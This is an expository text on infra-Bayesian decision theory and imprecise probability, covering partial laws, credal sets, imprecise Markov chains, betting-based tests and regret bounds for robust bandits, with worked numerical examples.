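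An agent can leave useless laws on its list if it combines the laws in the right way. Aryal and colleagues apply their distinction between ordinary and Knightian uncertainty to whole hypotheses. A classical mixture averages the hypotheses' lower expectations using prior weights, while a Knightian mixture takes the lowest of them. Suppose a useless law gives two actions a lower expected utility of −10 each, while a useful one gives them 4 and 1. With a weight of 0.9 on the useless law, the classical mixture gives −8.6 and −8.9, so the agent still prefers the first action. The useless law contributes the same amount to both values, so it doesn't affect the choice at any weight below 1. The Knightian mixture gives −10 for both actions, so the useful law has no effect on the choice. The same reasoning applies to a law under which every action turns out very well.

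A law can pass the check and still be unreasonable. Suppose a law places almost no limits on what can go wrong, except that the damage depends on how much fuel is available. Its worst outcome is −100 if the agent leaves its fuel alone and −10 if it burns the fuel first. Under a second, ordinary law, keeping the fuel is worth 1 and burning it is worth 0. In a classical mixture of the two, the agent burns its fuel as soon as the first law has a weight above 1/91, or about 1.1%. The first law passes the check because it distinguishes between actions, but its worst case is included only because the builder didn't rule it out. The builder should also ask which distribution produces the lower expectation and whether anyone has a reason to take that distribution seriously.

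### Where laws come from

For the transmitter and the sensor, the law comes from knowing how a device works. An agent in an unfamiliar world has no such knowledge, and Kosoy has suggested a more general source. The agent starts with a simplicity prior, which covers a vast range of complete hypotheses and gives each one less weight the longer its shortest description is. No agent can compute with such a prior, but for each hypothesis there may be a tractable law that coarsens it, keeping some of its features and leaving the rest free. Replacing each hypothesis with such a law gives a prior over laws.

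Many hypotheses can lead to the same law, and their weights add up. For example, two hypotheses with weights 0.5 and 0.3 may disagree about the message but agree that the transmitter repeats each bit. If both coarsen to the copying law, the law gets a weight of 0.8. The law can also be much simpler than any hypothesis behind it. Kusum measures a law's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes its bounds, and for the copying law that program is very short, however complicated the message is.

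*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* describes how to coarsen a hypothesis made up of states and transition probabilities. The builder sorts the states into groups. For each group and action, the builder takes the closed convex hull of the transition distributions from all states in the group, then keeps only the probabilities each distribution in the hull gives to the next group.

Suppose a full model of the tigers has three states: well connected, poorly connected and extinct. Without management, the tigers die out with probability 0.08 from the first state and 0.2 from the second. If the builder merges these two states into one called "alive", the hull of the collected probabilities is the conservation group's interval, [0.08, 0.2]. The group no longer needs to measure connectivity or predict how it will change.

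If the full model is true, it is compatible with the coarser law. So any lower expected utility the group calculates from the law is also guaranteed under the full model, as long as the utility does not depend on the distinctions the builder erased. The guarantee may be weaker than necessary. Suppose that, in the full model, poorly connected tigers that survive a year always become well connected. Their probability of surviving two years without management is then 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. The coarser law allows poor connectivity in both years, so its lower probability is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

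Coarsening also discards probabilities that the agent might have wanted to keep. If the group were 95% sure that the tigers are well connected, the interval would still run from 0.08 to 0.2. With only three states, the group has little reason to accept this loss, since it could compute with the full model. Coarsening makes more sense when the full model is too large to use, because the agent could not have averaged over the details anyway.

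Kosoy's suggestion does not specify which coarsening to use. Merging all three tiger states would produce a law that gives no information about survival, while merging none would leave the model as hard to use as before. It is also unclear how an agent could find a good coarsening of a hypothesis it lacks the resources to run. Kosoy expects that the class of laws probably contains a nontrivial one that coarsens the truth. This assumption is weaker than the Bayesian one that the truth itself is among the hypotheses, but even if it holds, the nontrivial law could still fail the chess test.

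## Extending a set from one observation to a whole sequence

The copying law describes whole sequences, but the IDM's intervals, contamination classes and most confidence regions describe a single observation. An agent who bets on several observations together needs a set of distributions over sequences, and a set for one observation does not determine it. The builder must also decide whether the source keeps the same distribution throughout, changes it over time, or changes it in response to earlier observations.

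### One set with three origins

Suppose a source emits one of three symbols, A, B or C, at each step. The agent's credal set for the next symbol contains every distribution that gives each symbol a probability of at least 0.2. No symbol can have a probability above 0.6, because the other two together have at least 0.4. The set is a triangle with corners (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

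Three builders could arrive at this triangle for unrelated reasons:

- One has seen each symbol once and uses the IDM with s = 2. A symbol with prior mean t has probability (1 + 2t)/5, which equals 0.2 + 0.4t.
- Another has the uniform distribution as a best estimate and contaminates it with ε = 0.4. A symbol to which the contamination gives probability q has probability 0.6/3 + 0.4q, or 0.2 + 0.4q.
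- A third reads the symbols from a sensor that outputs a random symbol with probability 0.6 and otherwise reports the true state. A symbol that is the true state with probability r appears with probability 0.6/3 + 0.4r, or 0.2 + 0.4r. This is the noisy sensor described by Kosoy, with more noise.

Since t, q and r can each be any distribution over the three symbols, the sets are identical if we include the limits of the IDM's priors. All three builders would therefore agree on the prices of each bet on the next symbol.

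### The probability that the next two symbols match

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next two symbols are the same. Its price depends on what the builder assumes about the sequence. The calculations below follow from the definitions and do not come from a published source.

Under the IDM, the agent adds the counts (1, 1, 1) to a Dirichlet prior of strength 2. The next symbol is A with probability (1 + 2t)/5, where t is A's prior mean. If it is A, the count for A goes up by one, and the next symbol is A again with probability (2 + 2t)/6. Multiplying these and adding the results for the three symbols gives

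P(match) = (12 + 4 × the sum of the squared prior means)/30.

The sum of squares is smallest, at 1/3, when the prior means are equal, and approaches 1 as one of them does. The probability of a match therefore ranges from 13.33/30 to 16/30, or 0.444 to 0.533.

Suppose instead that the source has one fixed distribution p somewhere in the triangle and draws each symbol independently from it. The probability of a match is then p_A² + p_B² + p_C². This ranges from 1/3 for the uniform distribution to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44 at a corner.

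If the draws are independent but the distribution may change between them, the first symbol has a distribution p and the second a distribution q, both in the triangle. The probability that the two symbols match is p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_C q_C. This is linear in each distribution when the other is fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur when p and q are both corners of the triangle. Using the same corner twice gives the maximum, 0.44, and using two different corners gives the minimum, 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.28.

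Finally, the second symbol's distribution may depend on the first symbol. The probability of repeating the first symbol can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, whichever symbol it was, and the probability that the two symbols match has the same range. This assumption extends the bounds Kusum used from two symbols to three. The measure μ must satisfy μ(σA) ≥ 0.2μ(σ) after every history σ, and likewise for B and C.

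| Assumption about the sequence | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|
| IDM with counts (1, 1, 1) and s = 2 | 0.444 | 0.533 |
| One fixed distribution in the triangle | 0.333 | 0.44 |
| Independent draws, distribution may change | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Distribution may depend on history | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first two ranges do not overlap. At a price of 0.442, an agent using the IDM would buy the ticket, and an agent assuming one fixed distribution in the triangle would sell it.

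The IDM's range is higher because the triangle limits only the average of the chances. When A's prior mean is close to 1, the chances average about (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but they could well be (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), which would give matches 81.5% of the time. The probability of a match is the sum of the squared averages plus the sum of the variances of the three chances, here 0.44 + 0.093. In terms of prediction, a first A is evidence that A is common, so it raises the probability of another A from 0.6 to 0.667.

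### Matching the assumption to the origin

The IDM needs no separate extension, since each of its priors already gives a distribution over whole sequences. The builder with the sensor has to ask whether the observed process can react to the readings.

If it cannot, both readings are true states with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise at least one reading is random, and the two match with probability 1/3. If m is the probability that the two true states are the same, the probability of a match is 0.84/3 + 0.16m, which runs from 0.28 to 0.44. Independent draws with a changing distribution give the same range, even though the true states here may depend on one another in any way. The ranges agree because, for any fixed sequence of states, the readings are independent and each has one of the triangle's corners as its distribution. Averaging over state sequences mixes these independent sequences,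 which cannot widen the range.

The wider range of 0.20 to 0.60 requires a process that reacts to earlier readings. For example, somebody could watch the sensor's display and set the next state to match the last reading. The second reading then repeats the first with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Kosoy's incomplete model allows this because its only constraints are bounds on the probabilities after every history. A builder who knows that nobody can see the readings could use a smaller set.

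For the contamination class, the builder must decide whether contamination affects each symbol separately or the whole sequence at once. Corrupt records are usually separate accidents, but if a theory of the source is wrong, it may be wrong about every symbol. To represent doubt about the theory, the builder gives weight 0.6 to independent uniform draws and 0.4 to an arbitrary distribution over sequences. The probability that two symbols match is again between 0.20 and 0.60. The probability that three symbols all match is between 0.067 and 0.467, compared with 0.04 to 0.36 when the bounds apply after every history. Doubt about the whole theory makes long runs of the same symbol more plausible because a single error can account for the entire run.

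### One choice or many

Alexander Appel illustrates a related difference with an adversary who controls a coin while the agent tries to predict the flips. The adversary either picks the coin's bias once, before the first flip, or picks a new bias before every flip.

If the coin's bias is fixed, the agent can learn from past flips using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. After 800 heads in 1,000 flips, the estimate is 0.799. If the true chance of heads is 0.8, an agent who always guesses the more likely side will be right about 80% of the time. The same method works for any other bias.

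If the adversary chooses again before every flip, the 800 heads have no bearing on the next flip. An adversary who knows the agent's rule can make every guess wrong by making tails certain whenever the rule predicts heads, and heads certain whenever it predicts tails. Guessing at random would still succeed half the time, as it does for the message bits, but random guessing doesn't require any past flips.

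Aryal and colleagues tested a maximin agent that repeatedly pulls one of two levers, or arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities each round. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It does so even if arm 1 has paid more often, because the mechanism could lower arm 1's probability once the agent switches.

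Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for someone who knew the true hypothesis. If the probabilities stay fixed within these ranges, always pulling arm 2 has a regret of at most 0.3 per round, reached when arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. Always pulling arm 1 has a regret of up to 0.5, reached when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. These figures overstate the case against Bayesian agents, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agents in this test priors concentrated on single points. They acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

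If the mechanism sets the two probabilities once and never changes them, an agent could try both arms for a while and then settle on the better one, which would keep its long-run regret per round close to zero. Yet an agent that applies maximin to whole policies would still pull arm 2 every time. In the worst case, the probabilities are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so each pull of arm 1 loses 0.1 on average compared with arm 2, and any policy that ever tries arm 1 has a lower expectation below 0.4. Assuming fixed probabilities makes learning possible but does not give a maximin agent a reason to learn. The agent would need another standard, such as low regret, or separate hypotheses about the arms with prior weights.

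### What convexity does to independence

The probability laws under which the observations are independent and identically distributed do not form a convex set, because observations can be dependent under a mixture of these laws. To get a credal set, the builder has to add all the mixtures.

De Finetti's theorem, which identifies what the builder adds, states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences (Halberstam and Hutchcroft, 2024, *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes*). Conversely, every mixture of i.i.d. sequences is exchangeable, because reordering the symbols does not change the probability of an i.i.d. sequence, and mixing preserves this property. So the closed convex hull of the i.i.d. sequences is exactly the set of exchangeable ones. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later proved that the i.i.d. sequences are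 the extreme points of this set, meaning the members that are not mixtures of other members.

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) describes a version of the theorem in which the observed frequencies of an exchangeable sequence converge to a limit with probability one. The agent does not know this limit in advance, and its beliefs about it act as the prior. If the source's fixed distribution lies in the triangle, the hull contains the exchangeable sequences whose limiting frequencies are certain to lie there too. The IDM's distributions are also exchangeable, but most are outside this hull because they give some probability to frequencies such as (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

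A mixture describes what an agent believes about the draws, so adding mixtures to the set doesn't assume that the source picks its own chances at random. Fortini and Petrone explain this with an urn of unknown composition. The composition was fixed before the draws, and nobody drew it from a prior. As with any hull, adding the mixtures makes no difference to a maximin agent.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence, or at least one that could continue without limit. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but their colours never match. Any mixture of i.i.d. sequences of two colours would make the colours match with probability at least 1/2.

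Exchangeability is informative even if the agent has no idea what the chances are. With three symbols and no limits on the chances, the probability that two draws from a fixed distribution match is at least 1/3. The agent would therefore pay 1/3 for a ticket on a match, although it would pay nothing for a ticket on any particular symbol. If the source may change its distribution between draws, the lower bound on a match falls to zero. Any fixed sequence, such as A, C, B, B, then counts as a series of independent draws, each from a distribution that gives one symbol probability 1. Mixing fixed sequences can produce any distribution over sequences, so independence alone places no constraint on the agent's credal set.

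### The Markov property with free transitions

A process has the Markov property if the next state depends on the past only through the present state. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, write the condition as

P(next state | all states so far) = P(next state | present state).

A process that satisfies the Markov property is a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and the chain is homogeneous if they are the same at every step.

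The Markov property gives a vacuous credal set if the transition probabilities are free to change over time. This limits its use as a partial law, even though it applies to many different processes and a builder can adopt it without knowing any transition probabilities. The argument is a direct derivation using the same fixed sequences as before, not a published theorem.

The set contains every fixed sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Such a sequence results when the transition at step n leads to xₙ₊₁ with certainty, whatever the present state. This process is a Markov chain because knowing earlier states cannot improve a prediction that is already certain.

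The closed convex hull contains every distribution μ over sequences, however much memory μ involves. For any number of steps N, we pick one fixed sequence beginning with each string of N states and give it the weight that μ gives the string. The result is a mixture of Markov chains with the same distribution as μ over the first N states. As N grows, these mixtures converge to μ, so μ is in the hull.

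A three-bit example shows how mixing sequences can introduce memory. The sequences 000, 010, 101 and 111 each have weight 1/4, and in all four the third bit equals the first. An agent who knows only the middle bit must give each value of the third bit probability 1/2, but an agent who also remembers the first bit can predict the third with certainty. The mixture is therefore not a Markov chain, although each of its four components is.

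Lower expectations lead to the same conclusion. A ticket's lower expectation over all Markov chains is its worst payout, because some fixed sequence produces that payout. Its lower expectation over all distributions is also its worst payout. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that, for finitely many outcomes, lower expectations determine a credal set uniquely, so the two sets must be the same for any finite number of steps.

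### Checking the law when the agent acts

The Markov property might be more useful where the agent's actions matter. In a Markov environment, the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the time, the latest observation and the latest action. Suppose again that these probabilities can take any values, and that the agent follows a deterministic policy, which fixes its action after every history.

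For any sequence of observations, some Markov environment produces that sequence whatever the agent does. This environment and the policy together determine a single history. Mixtures of such environments, and limits of these mixtures, give every distribution over histories in which the agent follows its policy. So the policy's lower expected utility is its utility under the worst possible sequence of observations, as it would be with no law. If utility depends only on the observations, every deterministic policy has the same lower expected utility, and the law fails in the same way as the law about legal chess positions.

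The derivation does not extend to policies that randomise. Suppose an agent writes down a 0 or a 1, sees a screen that is always blank, presses a button, and then sees a digit. It wins 1 if the digit differs from the one it wrote. An environment with a memory can always show the digit the agent wrote, so the agent wins 0. In a Markov environment, the digit can depend only on the time, the blank screen and the button press, none of which reveals what the agent wrote, so an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin wins with probability 1/2. For any deterministic policy, some Markov environment always shows the digit the agent wrote, and the policy's lower expectation is 0. The Markov property can therefore raise the lower expectation of an agent that has random bits the environment cannot read.

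### Known transitions

The simplest way to make the law informative is to fix the transition probabilities. Suppose a switch has two positions and stays where it is each day with probability 0.9. The agent knows nothing about its starting position. The switch is in the same position on the third day as on the first if it moves twice or not at all, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the agent can price a ticket on this event exactly.

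The set is convex because the law is linear in μ. For example, it requires μ(σ1) = 0.9μ(σ) for a history σ that ends in position 1. In Kosoy's more general construction, the builder specifies, at some times, the distribution of the next observation given the history, and leaves it unconstrained at other times. The copying law is the case where each specified distribution assigns probability 1 to one bit.

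### Bounded transitions

A builder who can bound the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, but not fix them, can use an imprecise Markov chain. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) defines such a chain by giving each state a credal set for the next state.

For example, suppose a working machine breaks down each day with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and a broken one is working again the next day with probability 0.5. If b is today's upper probability that the machine is broken, tomorrow's is 0.2(1 − b) + 0.5b, or 0.2 + 0.3b. This gives 0.2, 0.26, 0.278 and so on for a machine that works today, and 0.5, 0.35, 0.305 and so on for one that is broken. Both sequences approach 0.286. If b is instead today's lower probability, tomorrow's is 0.1 + 0.4b, which approaches 0.167 from either start. De Cooman and colleagues prove that,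 under quite weak conditions, the credal set converges to the same limit whatever the initial credal set. With free transitions, the range would have stayed at 0 to 1.

The bounds leave open how the transition probabilities may vary. T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, distinguish three sets the builder can use: only homogeneous Markov chains, all Markov chains including those whose transition probabilities change over time, or all processes whose next-state probabilities respect the bounds for the present state. Each set contains the one before it, so the bounds it gives are at least as wide.

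*Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) points out that members of the largest set need not be Markov chains. Krak and colleagues justify the name "imprecise Markov chain" on the grounds that the bounds on the next state depend only on the present one. The largest set is also the one that fits infra-Bayesian partial laws, since it is defined by linear constraints that apply after every history.

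The three-symbol source shows what the extra members add. Let the triangle be the credal set for the next symbol after each of A, B and C. If every member must be a Markov chain, the upper probability that the third symbol matches the first is 0.44. A chain that repeats each symbol with probability 0.6 gives this value, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the next symbol may also depend on earlier ones, the source can return to the first symbol with probability 0.6 whatever the second one was, so the upper probability is 0.60. When transitions are bounded, the hull of the Markov chains therefore keeps part of the Markov property. T'Joens and De Bock still leave such hulls out of their study. They think these sets lack a clear meaning, and the hull has the same lower and upper expectations as the chains.

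Upper probabilities can also depend on whether transition probabilities may change over time. In an example that T'Joens and De Bock use, the process can move from state a to state b with any probability, but it always returns to a after a visit to b. If it starts in b, it must be in a at the second step, so to be in b at the fourth step it has to stay in a once and then move to b. If the probability of moving is a constant q, this has probability (1 − q)q, which is at most 1/4. If the probability can change between steps, the process can stay with certainty and then move with certainty, so the upper probability is 1.

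The builder can avoid the choice for some bets. T'Joens and De Bock show that all three sets give the same long-run bounds on time averages if the process can reach some group of states from every state and has a positive lower probability of entering that group from outside it. In their example, the process can spend at most half its time in b under any of the three assumptions, even though the upper probability of being in b at a given late step can be 1. An agent who used the single-step figure to price a bet on the average would set its selling price twice as high as necessary.

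Krak and colleagues prove a similar result for expected waiting times and for the probability of ever reaching a state. In the machine example, the expected time until a working machine breaks down is between 5 and 10 days (1/0.2 and 1/0.1). The bounds are the same whether the breakdown probability is constant, changes from day to day or depends on the machine's history.

### Transitions that stay constant

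The builder can also leave the transition probabilities unbounded but require them to be the same at every step, as if an adversary chose them once. The law then constrains the agent's prices before any data arrive. If a chain with states 0 and 1 starts in 0 and stays there with probability p, the probability that the next two states are 0 and then 1 is p(1 − p). This is at most 0.25, so an agent would sell a ticket that pays 1 on this event for 0.25. If the transition probabilities could change between steps, the agent would not sell it for less than 1.

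The closed convex hull of the homogeneous Markov chains on finitely many states consists of their mixtures. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) characterised these mixtures by partial exchangeability, a weaker form of exchangeability. A sequence is partially exchangeable if any two finite strings with the same starting state and the same number of each kind of transition have the same probability.

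For instance, the strings 00101 and 01001 both start with 0, and each contains one transition from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. Partial exchangeability requires them to be equally probable. The string 00011 also has three 0s and two 1s, so full exchangeability would give it the same probability. But its transitions are different, so partial exchangeability allows it a different probability.

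Diaconis and Freedman proved that a recurrent process, one that keeps returning to its starting state, is a mixture of Markov chains exactly when it is partially exchangeable. Without recurrence, a partially exchangeable process may not be such a mixture. Halberstam and Hutchcroft give the example of the fixed sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on, which is partially exchangeable. No mixture of homogeneous chains produces it with certainty, because a chain would have to stay in 0 on its first visit and leave on its second. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … has only two states and also never returns to 0, and it fails to be a mixture for the same reason.

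In 2024, Halberstam and Hutchcroft settled the case of partially exchangeable processes that visit each state only finitely often. For any given starting state and number of transitions between each pair of states, at most one such process has those values with certainty. They also describe the mixed case, in which a process passes through some states, leaves them for good, and then behaves like a recurrent Markov chain on the rest. Partial exchangeability alone admits all these processes, so a builder who wants only the hull of the homogeneous chains also needs some condition on returns.

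Constant transitions also let an agent use data on past transitions to estimate later ones. In the record of draws that alternated perfectly between red and black, the IDM put the probability of red close to 1/2, because it used only the colour counts. An agent who assumes constant transitions can instead count how often red followed black, which in that record was every time.

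## Testing partial laws against data and learning which hold

One failed copy refutes the copying law, however many copies succeeded before it. A law that allows exceptions is harder to refute. Suppose the signal passes through a noisy channel, and the agent's law requires each copy to succeed with probability at least 0.9, regardless of earlier outcomes. This law allows failures, so the agent needs a rule for how many failures are enough to reject it.

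### A test that works for any message

The agent can test this law by placing imaginary bets against it. It starts with a wealth of 1, which it multiplies by 3 whenever a copy fails and by 7/9 whenever a copy succeeds. If copies succeed with probability exactly 0.9, the expected multiplier is

0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

A higher probability of success makes the expected multiplier smaller. So if the law is true, the agent cannot expect to gain from any of these bets.

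The agent rejects the law at the 5% level if its wealth ever reaches 20. Six failures in 20 copies are enough, because they raise its wealth to 3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴, or about 21.6, whatever order they come in. Five failures would raise it to only 5.6.

To see why the threshold is 20, suppose the agent stops betting when its wealth reaches 20. If the law is true, no bet raises the agent's expected wealth, so it stays at 1 or below. Wealth is never negative, so if the agent reaches 20 with probability q, its expected wealth is at least 20q. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. In general, such bets multiply wealth by c or more with probability at most 1/c. This result is called Ville's inequality, after the mathematician Jean Ville.

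The argument makes no assumption about the message bits. Before each copy, the law limits the probability of failure given everything that has happened so far, including the message and the agent's current wealth. Even a sender who watched the agent's wealth and chose message bits to cause a false rejection could not raise its probability above 5%. This 5% limit holds for every distribution in the credal set, so the agent can reject the whole set at once.

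The agent can also check its wealth after every copy. If it had decided in advance to stop at 20 copies, an ordinary binomial test would reject the law after only five failures, because the law gives five or more failures a probability of at most 4.3%. Repeating the binomial test after every copy would cause too many false rejections, just as recomputing a confidence interval does. The betting test needs one more failure here, but it lets the agent stop at any time.

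The multipliers 3 and 7/9 are the ratios 0.3/0.1 and 0.7/0.9, so these bets suit an agent who suspects a failure rate of 0.3. At that rate, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 copies. At a failure rate of 0.15, the law is still false, but the agent's wealth tends to shrink, and the test will probably never reject the law. To cover both cases, the agent can split its initial wealth equally between these bets and a series of smaller bets, which multiply the wealth placed on them by 1.5 at each failure and by 17/18 at each success. At a failure rate of 0.15, the smaller bets would typically need about 300 copies to bring the agent's total wealth to 20.

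### A prior over laws

An infra-Bayesian agent usually holds many laws and gives each a prior weight. It judges a plan by the weighted average of the plan's lower expected utilities under these laws, which is the classical mixture that Aryal and colleagues describe.

Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket on each of the next 100 pairs. A ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the pair matches. The agent gives a weight of 0.02 to the copying law, 0.49 to a law under which the second bit of each pair is a fair coin toss, and 0.49 to a law that allows anything. The plans have these lower expected gains:

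| Plan | Copying law | Coin-toss law | Anything allowed | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy every ticket | 40 | −10 | −60 | −33.5 |
| Buy no tickets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy until the first mismatch | 40 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.41 |

The agent prefers to buy until the first mismatch, although it gives the copying law a weight of only 2%. The agent therefore learns from the data. It keeps buying while the pairs match, and if the first pair doesn't match, it stops after losing 0.6.

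These calculations don't use a probability for the message bits. Ten matches in a row have probability 1 under the copying law and 1/1,024 under the coin-toss law, so they favour the copying law by 1,024 to 1 whatever the message was. The free bits therefore cannot lead the agent to wrong conclusions about the regular ones, which is what happened to the Bayesian forecaster in the earlier calculation.

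Many laws do not give the data a single probability. If each copy succeeds with probability at least 0.9, the probability of ten successes in ten copies could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1. The infra-Bayesian update therefore keeps a record for each distribution in the set. It multiplies each distribution by the probability that distribution gave to the data, then adds a constant for what the plan would have earned if the data had been different.

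Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a plan would have earned 1 if the data had been different. Distribution P gave the actual data probability 0.5, and distribution Q gave them 0.01. If the plan's expected utility given the data is x under P and y under Q, its total expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5x under P and 0.99 + 0.01y under Q. P predicted the data better, and it determines the worst case whenever x is below 0.98. Without the constants 0.5 and 0.99, the totals would be 0.5x and 0.01y, and Q would usually determine the worst case because it predicted the data badly. The constants also keep the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it judged best at the start.

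### The charge of pessimism

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each law and averages across laws, so how pessimistic it is depends on which laws it holds and how it weights them. This is a reply to a common objection to maximin, that an agent who always assumes the worst would never do anything useful because something terrible could follow from any action.

A narrower law can make the free bits predictable. Under the copying law alone, the agent refuses to bet on message bits. Suppose it also holds a law under which each message bit is a 1 with probability at least 0.7, and that a ticket on a 1 costs 0.5. The agent could buy a ticket on every message bit and stop if its total losses reach 5. This plan loses at most 5 under the copying law. Under the narrower law, it gains about 2,000 on average over 10,000 message bits, because the probability of stopping early is only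 about 0.02%. The plan is better than not betting if the narrower law has more than about 0.25% of the weight.

A law under which all actions are equally bad does not affect the choice, like the useless law in the earlier example. Laws that describe real dangers usually make some actions better than others, but their influence is limited too. Suppose the agent gives 5% of the weight to a law under which an earthquake may destroy its work at any moment. Storing a spare copy elsewhere gains 1 under this law and only loses value under the others. The agent will store the copy only if that loss is less than about 0.053, which is a sensible limit for such a precaution.

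This answers the general objection, but an agent can still be too pessimistic. If the message follows a pattern that none of the agent's laws describes, the agent will keep treating the message bits as unpredictable. A law with an extreme worst case can also dominate the agent's choice even with a small weight, as it did for the agent that burned its fuel.

### One forecaster for many laws

In 2017, Kosoy proved that a single forecaster can learn every true law on a countable list. A law is true if its credal set contains the true distribution. After each history, the forecaster produces one distribution over everything that might follow. With probability one, the distance between this forecast and each true law's credal set, conditioned on the history, approaches zero. This holds even if the sender sees each forecast before choosing the next message bit.

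For the copying law, the forecaster's probability of a match approaches 1, both for the next pair and for the pair any fixed number of places ahead.

The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. Gamblers can buy any bet at its expected value under the current forecast. For each law and each tolerance, Kosoy includes a gambler who bets only when the forecast is further from the law's set than the tolerance. Because the set is convex, some bet then has an expected value above its price under every distribution in the set. For example, if a message bit is 1 and the forecast probability that its copy is 1 is only 0.8, the copying law's gambler can pay 0.8 for a ticket that is worth 1 under the law.

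The forecaster has to choose prices that stop the gamblers from getting rich. Suppose one gambler buys 0.99 − p tickets whenever the price p is below 0.99. If the forecaster sets the price at 0.99 or higher, that gambler buys nothing and so gains nothing. Such prices are harder to find when there are many gamblers who disagree, but a fixed-point theorem shows that some forecast always prevents the group as a whole from making a profit, whatever happens next. Each gambler has a limited budget, scaled so that the group's possible losses add up to a finite amount. If one gambler won without limit, the others would have to lose without limit, and their budgets prevent that.

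If a law is true, its gambler has an advantage in every bet it makes, equal to at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. If the gambler's bets added up to an infinite amount, it would win without limit with probability one. Since it cannot win without limit, its total bets must be finite. This is possible only if the forecasts' distance from the law's set settles within the gambler's tolerance or arbitrarily close to it. The law has a gambler for every tolerance, however small, so the distance goes to zero.

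The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the forecaster could make bad forecasts for a very long time before converging. The theorem also proves that the forecaster exists but gives no practical way to compute it. The forecasts include probabilities for the message bits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that those probabilities are reliable, so it doesn't protect an agent that bets on them.

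Convergence is also weaker for the distant future. In the copying example, Kosoy's distance measure halves the weight of a disagreement for each further step ahead. The forecaster could therefore be nearly certain that the next thousand pairs will match while giving probability zero to all future pairs matching. By contrast, a Bayesian forecaster with the true distribution among its hypotheses eventually makes reliable forecasts even for events arbitrarily far ahead.

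### Learning which action to take

An agent that both forecasts and acts must also learn which actions are good. Results on this problem usually bound the agent's regret. An agent that knew the true law could choose the action with the highest lower expected reward, V. The learning agent's regret over T rounds is T × V minus the total reward it expects to collect in the worst environment the law allows. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

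The 2024 work on imprecise bandits, which later papers call robust bandits, includes an example about traffic lights. Each day, a city chooses how long the lights at two intersections stay red and green. People from one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and other drivers use a road that crosses both routes. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the crossing road are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema is unconstrained and may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves.

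Kosoy explains why the usual methods don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandit methods assume that each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of rewards. Adversarial methods allow the rewards to change, but with infinitely many settings they need the reward to vary with the setting in some regular way. That may not hold here, because a small change to the lights could abruptly change where people drive. A law about total trips requires neither fixed reward distributions nor this regularity.

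For laws made up of linear equations like those in the traffic example, Kosoy proved that regret can grow like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the best action beats the alternatives by a clear margin, suitably defined, regret can grow only logarithmically. However, this regret is measured against the waiting time the city could have guaranteed by knowing the two constants, which is a more modest target than the best fixed setting for the traffic that actually occurred.

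In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended this approach to a much wider range of problems. Their agent also uses a betting market with one bettor for each law, and the bettors' starting wealth serves as the prior. A bettor gains wealth when its law is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. If there are 1,000 laws, with 99% probability the forecasts' total error relative to any true law is at most about 12.2, however many rounds the agent plays. The error in each round is a squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

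Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose the true law guarantees that an action yields an average reward of at least 0.7, the action actually yields 0.8, and the market forecasts 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the law, but an agent relying on it will keep receiving less than it expects. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. This limits the total overestimate to an amount that grows like √T.

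For robust linear bandits, the new regret bound grows in proportion to Z√T, where Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the laws. The earlier bound grew in proportion to Z²√T. A second new bound covers problems like the one about tigers, where each state and action has its own credal set for what happens next. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, this bound grows like H√(S³AT). The best previous bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new one is better when there are many episodes. This second result assumes that at least one behaviour the law allows keeps the expected total reward in an episode to 1 or less.

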